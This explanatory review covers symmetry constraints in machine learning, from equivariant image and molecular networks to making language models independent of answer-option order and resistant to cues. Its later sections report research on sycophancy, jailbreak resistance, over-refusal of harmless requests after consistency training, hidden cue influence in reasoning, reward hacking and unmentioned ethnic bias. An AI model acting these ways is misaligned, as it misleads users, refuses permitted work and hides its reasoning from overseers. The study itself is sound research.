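A hard constraint leaves fewer weights to estimate, so it can improve predictions even if the symmetry is not quite true. A linear model shows when this happens. Suppose the correct output is a weighted sum of d inputs plus noise with variance σ², and the inputs are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Split the true weights into a symmetric part, which k numbers determine, and an asymmetric part with squared length b². If we fit n training examples by least squares, the expected squared error on new examples, not counting the noise, is

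- without the constraint: σ²d / (n − d − 1)
- with the constraint: b² + (σ² + b²)k / (n − k − 1).

The term b² is the approximation error, which more data can't remove. It also appears next to σ² because the constrained model can't fit the asymmetric part of the target, which acts as extra noise. In return, the constrained model estimates k numbers instead of d.

For quarter-turns of a 28 by 28 image, d is 784 and k is 196. With σ² = 1, the errors are:

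| Training examples | No constraint | Constraint, b² = 0 | Constraint, b² = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The slightly wrong constraint reduces the error to a third with 2,000 examples but nearly triples it with 20,000. For large n, the constraint helps roughly when b² is less than σ²(d − k)/n, so the symmetry must be closer to exact as the amount of data grows.

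*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* calculates the savings for linear models with an exact symmetry (b = 0 here). Deep networks have no such simple formula. Petrache and Trivedi, whose theoretical work Brehmer and colleagues cite, study the same trade-off under approximate symmetry.

### Allowing for a partial symmetry

Sometimes the designer can make the symmetry exact by including the information that breaks it in the network's input. In Brehmer and colleagues' collision task, gravity distinguishes the vertical from other directions, so they treat gravity's direction as part of the scene and rotate it along with the objects. The same idea works for digits if each image comes with an arrow that marks which way is up. Turning a 6 upside down together with its arrow gives a 9 with an arrow pointing down, which is a different input from an upright 9, so an exactly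 invariant classifier can still tell a 6 from a 9.

If the source of the asymmetry isn't known, each layer can add an unconstrained part to an equivariant one. The Residual Pathway Prior, which *Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries* uses for comparison, does this in much the same way as ACE. Its loss penalises the squared weights of both parts, but penalises those of the unconstrained part much more heavily, for example 100 times as strongly. This discourages the network from using the unconstrained part unless it improves the predictions considerably.

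In their 2023 paper, Kim and colleagues use a separate weight penalty for each symmetry. All the penalties start at the same strength. Early in training, the method compares how far the weights are from each symmetry and reduces the penalty most for the symmetries the weights violate most. Resilient ACE instead learns a separate allowance for each layer.

One of their tests was to predict the moment of inertia of five particles, which is symmetric under all rotations and reflections in three dimensions. They then added terms to the target that broke some or all of these symmetries. The table gives the mean squared errors:

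| Exact symmetry of the task | Ordinary network | Hard constraint, all three axes | Free branch | Separate penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three axes | 4.25 | 1.13 | 2.66 | 0.27 |
| x-axis only | 2.84 | 62.36 | 2.06 | 0.25 |
| y-axis only | 2.78 | 29.11 | 1.72 | 0.56 |
| z-axis only | 2.69 | 46.32 | 1.86 | 0.32 |
| None | 6.81 | 10.65 | 4.16 | 0.34 |

The hard constraint helped when it was correct but made results much worse when only one axis was symmetric. A hard constraint on only the correct axis gave errors between 1.56 and 1.75, lower than the ordinary network's. Separate penalties did best in every row, including the first, where the hard constraint was exactly right, so their advantage must also have another cause, perhaps easier training. On a second task, the separate penalties were only slightly better than the ordinary network in two of four versions.

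The right symmetry can also differ from one image to the next. A round plate looks the same after any rotation about its centre, but in a photograph taken at an angle it appears as an ellipse, and rotating an ellipse changes how it looks. The ellipse does stay the same if we stretch it into a circle, rotate the circle and squash it back. If D is the squashing and A the rotation, the combined transformation is DAD⁻¹. For an ellipse twice as wide as it is high, a quarter-turn of the plate takes the point (x, y) to (−2y, x/2), and four quarter-turns return the point to where it started.

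*Aligning Network Equivariance with Data Symmetry* (Tan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to image restoration. A small additional network predicts three numbers from each image that determine D, and the main network uses convolutions that are equivariant to the resulting transformations. The paper reports that this method removes noise and rain from images and increases their resolution better than ordinary or fixed equivariant networks do.

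They also define symmetry for a whole dataset instead of a single image. A dataset's asymmetry is the most that the average of a measured image feature can change when all the images are transformed. They prove that this asymmetry, plus an error from the pixel grid, limits the equivariance error of the best possible restoration method. A nearly equivariant network therefore suits nearly symmetric data.

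Their theory assumes that an image and its transformed copies receive the same group of transformations, so exact equivariance fails if the small network predicts a different D for a transformed copy. Adapting D also wouldn't help a classifier separate 6s from 9s. A half-turn reverses both coordinates, so DAD⁻¹ is the same half-turn for every D. Keeping this symmetry isn't a problem in image restoration, where the output should turn with the input.

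### Average accuracy and worst-case reliability

The best argument for learning a symmetry is that users care about the total error, and asymmetry is often a small part of it, as Shen and colleagues found in several molecular networks. If an unconstrained network trains faster, the extra training can reduce the rest of the error by more than the asymmetry adds. Users who need more symmetry can average the predictions over rotations. The PET paper did this for its leaderboard results, though the averaging significantly changed only the relaxed structures.

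The best argument for exact symmetry is that a good average can hide failures in particular orientations. Suppose one network has an error of 10 in every orientation of a molecule. Another has an error of 6 in 98% of orientations and 40 in the remaining 2%, which gives an average of 6.7. The second network is better on average, but a simulation that passes through one of the bad orientations could go badly wrong.

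Other software may also rely on the symmetry. To calculate thermal conductivity, the program Phonopy shifts atoms slightly and uses the force field to find the resulting forces. On its automatic setting, it uses the crystal's symmetry to skip some of the shifts. Rhodes and colleagues compared the errors on a thermal conductivity benchmark, where lower is better:

| Network | Shifts in both directions | Automatic setting |
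|---|---|---|
| Orb-v3 without the rotation penalty | 0.222 | 0.868 |
| Orb-v3 with the rotation penalty | 0.232 | 0.365 |
| MACE (equivariant) | 0.412 | 0.412 |

Without the penalty, Orb was more accurate than MACE in the full calculation but much less accurate on the automatic setting. The penalty slightly increased Orb's error in the full calculation, but with it Orb was more accurate than MACE on both. Orb's error still rose by more than half from the full calculation to the automatic setting, while MACE's didn't change.

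Exact symmetry also makes testing easier. If a network fails in 2% of a molecule's orientations, a test with 100 random rotations has a 13% chance of missing every failure. An exactly equivariant force field needs testing in only one orientation, because its error is the same size in all of them. Each new molecule still needs its own test with either type of network.

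## Can symmetry constraints make language models consistent?

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question usually shouldn't affect which one a language model chooses. Reorderings form an exact group, so designers can use either hard or soft constraints. Other changes that shouldn't matter, such as a user mentioning an opinion, don't form a group, so designers rely mainly on training to handle them.

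### Reordering the options

Suppose a model must choose the largest planet from the options A: Mars, B: Jupiter and C: Venus, and it gives the letters the probabilities (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). Let g move each option down one place and the last option to the top. The list becomes A: Venus, B: Mars, C: Jupiter, and the probabilities should become (0.2, 0.1, 0.7). This property is equivariance, f(gx) = g f(x), where g reorders the options in the input x and the probabilities in the output f(x). The chosen letter changes from B to C, while the chosen planet is invariant.

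*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go et al., 2026) distinguishes this condition from a weaker one, which requires only that the model choose the same option in every order. If the model gave (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) for the second list, it would still choose Jupiter and meet the weaker condition, but not the exact one.

### How order-sensitive are current models?

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, moved the options of each question through every cyclic order. They counted how often a model's choice changed at least once, on exam questions from 57 subjects (MMLU) and on school science questions (ARC-Challenge):

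| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.3% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.7% | 30.0% |

These are small models from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

A model can change its answers often without favouring any position overall. When Hanna and Feng told Llama to reason before answering MMLU questions, its accuracy became almost the same wherever the correct option appeared. The standard deviation across positions fell from 5.6 to 0.8 percentage points, but the model's choice still changed on 53.3% of questions.

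Liu and colleagues tested ten decision models, which choose among given options in a single pass, for example to route customer requests or pick an AI agent's next tool. They compared average accuracy with worst-case accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly in every tested order of the options. On a harder version of MMLU, worst-case accuracy was 13.5% to 64.2% lower than average accuracy, in relative terms.

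The loss grew with the number of options. On a task of identifying what a user wants, OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy in the worst case with 4 options, but only 44.2% with 151. Part of this difference comes from the test design, because Liu and colleagues tested as many orders as there were options, which gave the model more chances to fail when there were more options.

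### Building in order independence

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer's attention layers, each token's new representation is a weighted average of information from the tokens. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the model gets the order from position information in each token and from a mask that limits each average to the token itself and earlier tokens.

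*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) changes both the token positions and the attention mask. If the question ends at position 9, the answer options Mars, Jupiter and Venus all start at position 10. The new mask lets each option attend to the question but not to the other options, while the text after the options can attend to all of them. Reordering the options then changes neither the position of any token nor which tokens it can attend to. Every attention layer adds up the same terms in a different order, so the answer stays the same.

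*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) shows that shared positions aren't enough without the mask. The statements "Ann is tall" and "Bob is short" contain the same words at the same positions as "Ann is short" and "Bob is tall". If every token can attend to every other, the model can't match each adjective to the right person.

The options also can't have letters or numbers in front of them, because these would bring back an order. The model has to answer with the text of the option.

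McIlroy-Young and colleagues applied their method to existing models without retraining. With Llama 2 models, accuracy on MMLU was within or above the middle half of the results for the 24 possible answer orders. With Llama 3, accuracy was about as low as with the worst order. One likely reason is that the models had never seen the method's positions and masks in training.

Egressy and Stühmer therefore fine-tuned models with a similar design. On ARC-Challenge, an ordinary Gemma 2B model averaged 56.3% accuracy over all orders but answered only 26.9% of questions correctly in every order. Their version scored 65.0% on both measures. When models were fine-tuned on one of four benchmarks and tested on the other three, their design was the most accurate in 10 of the 12 cases, so its symmetry didn't reduce accuracy on unfamiliar questions. In practice, they needed 32-bit arithmetic for exact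 invariance, because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding.

*Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses shared positions and blocked attention in models that process both images and text.

Group averaging over all orders would also work, but it takes too many runs as the list grows. A common shortcut is to average only over rotations of the list. These form a subgroup, so the average is equivariant to rotations but not to other reorderings. For example, rotating Mars, Jupiter, Venus never produces Jupiter, Mars, Venus. On questions with ten options, Liu and colleagues found that averaging over all ten rotations left worst-case accuracy 8.7 points below average accuracy. Averaging over eight random orders left a slightly smaller gap of 7.8 points.

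Canonicalisation here means sorting the options before the model sees them. *RoToR* (2025) uses a fixed sort order to assign positions inside the model. Sorting makes the answers consistent but doesn't remove any preference for certain positions. If a model favours the first option and the list is alphabetical, it will consistently favour options early in the alphabet.

Some questions don't have the symmetry. If one option reads "both A and B", reordering the others changes what it means. An option such as "all of the above" makes no sense without the other options. Hanna and Feng had models score each option separately, which is order-independent by design. On the 78 MMLU questions with such options, separate scoring was 12 to 23 percentage points less accurate than ordinary prompting. Blocking attention between options is less restrictive, because the token that produces the answer can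 still compare them.

### Shuffling the options in training

The soft alternative is data augmentation with shuffled options. Liu and colleagues compared it with hard constraints on the same model, which had 1.7 billion parameters, using seven datasets. "Tree attention" is their name for shared positions with blocked attention between options:

| Method | Average accuracy | Drop in the worst case (points) |
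|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one pass through the data | 67.9% | 10.4 |
| Four passes, same order each time | 67.1% | 14.2 |
| Four passes, new order each time | 67.7% | 9.5 |
| Average over eight random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 |
| Separate encoding of question and options | 60.5% | 0 |
| Tree attention without retraining | 66.8% | 0 |
| Tree attention with training | 67.9% | 0 |

Shuffling cut the drop by a third compared with four passes in a fixed order, which is the fairer comparison. It barely improved on the baseline because repeating the data made the model more order-sensitive, probably through overfitting, and this cancelled most of the benefit of shuffling. Tree attention removed the drop without lowering average accuracy. Separate encoding was much less accurate because the model had to represent each option without seeing the question. On questions containing a negation, such as "which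 is NOT", it scored 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the baseline.

Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, made a similar comparison with Laya, a decision model with 421 million parameters. They tested it on 951 questions, with labels written and checked by another language model. The table shows how often reordering changed the answer:

| Version of Laya | All questions | English only | Average accuracy |
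|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 25.8% | 19.7% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuned without shuffling | 11.4% | 8.3% | 86.6% |
| Fine-tuned with shuffling | 7.2% | 4.5% | 86.3% |
| Fine-tuned with an order-independent layout | 0.5% | 0.3% | 86.0% |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself, and shuffling added a smaller amount.

The remaining questions were in 12 languages absent from the fine-tuning data, so they tested the models on new inputs. Judging by the table, the shuffled model changed its answer on about 12% of these questions, compared with 4.5% of the English ones. With the order-independent layout, the rate was about 1%. The shuffled model was also much less accurate in some of these languages, so part of the difference may come from uncertain answers that any small change could alter.

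### Training a model to ignore a cue

Models also change their answers when a prompt contains a cue that should be irrelevant. The best-known case is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a training method for this problem, known as BCT. The model first answers a plain question x. The designer then adds a cue, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B, to produce a new prompt w(x). Finally, fine-tuning teaches the model to give its original answer y to the new prompt by minimising

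−log p(y | w(x)).

Like a symmetry penalty, this loss doesn't need correct labels. But y comes from the model before fine-tuning and stays fixed, so the model can't lower the loss by giving every question the same answer. The cue points to a random option, which is sometimes the correct one, so the model learns to ignore the cue rather than oppose it.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo with one type of cue, a suggested answer, worded in many ways. They tested it on different datasets and on eight other types of cue. For most types, the table shows how many percentage points more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it, but for "Are you sure?" and the order of two answers, the table shows how often the model changed its answer. They trained the control model on its own answers to questions without cues.

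| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two answers | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight held-out types | 43 | 38 | 27 |

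The effect carried over to most of the held-out cue types but was usually much weaker than on the trained cue. Training with varied wordings of the suggested answer reduced the average on held-out types by 37%, compared with 20% for a single wording.

BCT did not reduce sensitivity to order any more than the control did. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because changing the order adds no text for the model to ignore. A model can therefore learn to ignore many kinds of misleading remarks without learning a symmetry that doesn't involve such remarks.

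### Later results on consistency training

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied BCT to larger models and compared it with a method that matches the model's internal activations on the plain and altered prompts. On new questions with the same kind of cue, Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong suggestion 79.5% of the time after BCT, up from 67.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 89.2% of the time, up from 86.0%. Matching activations worked about as well for Gemma but had little effect on Gemini.

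They also trained the models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so the model will answer it. On one test set, BCT reduced the success rate of these attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, whereas training the model to match activations reduced it only to 52.2%. The tests mixed familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks, so they don't show how well the training worked on unfamiliar ones alone.

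BCT also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. The share it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9% on one test set and from 98.1% to 73.1% on another. This resembles the loss of sensitivity under symmetry penalties, because the model responded less to differences that matter. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would help.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that BCT can also make a cue's influence harder to notice in the model's reasoning. After BCT, the model mentioned the cue less often on questions where the cue still changed its answer. BCT trains the model to copy the answer it gave without the cue, and because that answer never mentions the cue, the model also learns not to mention it.

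Their alternative compares only how often the model chooses the answer the cue points to. Suppose this happens in 40% of responses with the cue and 5% without it. If p is the first rate, q the second, and T is 1 for a response that follows the cue and 0 otherwise, each response to the prompt with the cue earns a reward of

−(p − q)(T − p).

A response gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21 if it follows the cue and 0.14 if it doesn't. Training therefore pushes the rate at which the model follows the cue towards 5%, but still allows it to discuss the cue.

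Imran and colleagues trained two models on one cue, arguments for a wrong answer, and tested them on five others. On Llama 3.1 8B, BCT and the new method reduced the influence of the held-out cues by similar amounts. On GPT-OSS-20B, the new method reduced their average influence, but BCT did not because it increased the influence of one cue, in which the prompt made it look as if the model had given a wrong answer earlier in the conversation. Neither model became less likely to mention the held-out cues.

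*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) also reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on some types of cue, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer one option, resisted types they had not seen in training.

Consistent answers can still be bad. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 models they had fine-tuned to misbehave. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, in about 80% of runs. But every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it, reducing it in only 12% to 42% of runs.

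These methods included BCT, which had reduced sycophancy in the earlier studies. One possible reason for the difference is that BCT trains the model to copy its own answers, so the result can only be as good as those answers. Irpan and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their jailbreak experiments by keeping only harmful requests that the model had refused without the jailbreak added.

### Where the group structure ends

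Adding a cue isn't a group action. Applying it twice adds two remarks instead of restoring the original prompt, and a prompt with no remark has nothing to remove. Deleting every cue before the model reads the prompt would, in principle, be another form of canonicalisation. But Imran and colleagues point out that cues are often spread through the text, so there may be no separate passage to delete.

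Paraphrases raise further problems. Two different questions can have the same shorter version, so shortening has no inverse. Small changes in meaning also add up:

- Is it safe to take two tablets?
- Is it safe to take a couple of tablets?
- Is it safe to take a few tablets?
- Is it safe to take several tablets?

Each question is close in meaning to the one before, but the first and last may have different right answers. An exactly invariant model would have to answer all four the same way. Chaining small rotations extends a symmetry to the whole rotation group, but chaining these small changes in meaning extends it to questions that may need different answers.

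Invariance can be defined without a group, by sorting prompts into classes that should receive the same answer. One could then define a group that shuffles the prompts within each class, but this doesn't help in practice because the original problem is deciding which prompts belong together.

The right classes also depend on the task. A user's opinion doesn't affect which planet is largest, but it does affect which restaurant the user would enjoy. Enforcing the wrong symmetry makes some correct answers impossible, as with the digits 6 and 9.

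Swapping two names is mathematically simpler. If we swap Alice and Ahmed throughout a text, doing it again restores the original, so the swap and the do-nothing operation form a group. Averaging the model's outputs over both versions would therefore make a yes-or-no decision exactly invariant to this swap.

A name can also suggest a person's ethnicity. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that two models favoured minority applicants because of cues to race or ethnicity, which the models rarely mentioned in their reasoning. Averaging over two names wouldn't remove the influence of similar cues elsewhere in an application.

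### Moral consistency as equivariance

A speculative proposal on an online forum would extend equivariance to moral and legal principles. In its main example, a model reads about an embezzlement case and recommends what to do. If the name of the accused changes, only the name in the recommendation should change. The hope is that correcting the model on one case would correct it on all equivalent cases, much as an equivariant image network can learn from fewer examples.

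The author calls this a research direction and admits it isn't obvious how to build such a network. They suggest starting with a toy language model that can produce only two-word sentences.

The author also raises an objection to the example. The law should treat a random assault on Ahmed the same as an identical one on Colin, but investigators might have reason to ask different questions in the two cases, presumably because one attack is more likely to have a racist motive. The name is then evidence about the situation, and a model forced to ignore it would lose that evidence.

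A commenter who designs equivariant networks replied that symmetries built into an architecture hold outside the training distribution. This is true of exact groups, and order-independent attention shows that such symmetries can be built into language models. But the commenter's examples were swapping two inputs and shifting them, which are easy to define. To build in a moral principle, someone would first have to specify which changes to a situation are morally irrelevant and how each should change the answer.
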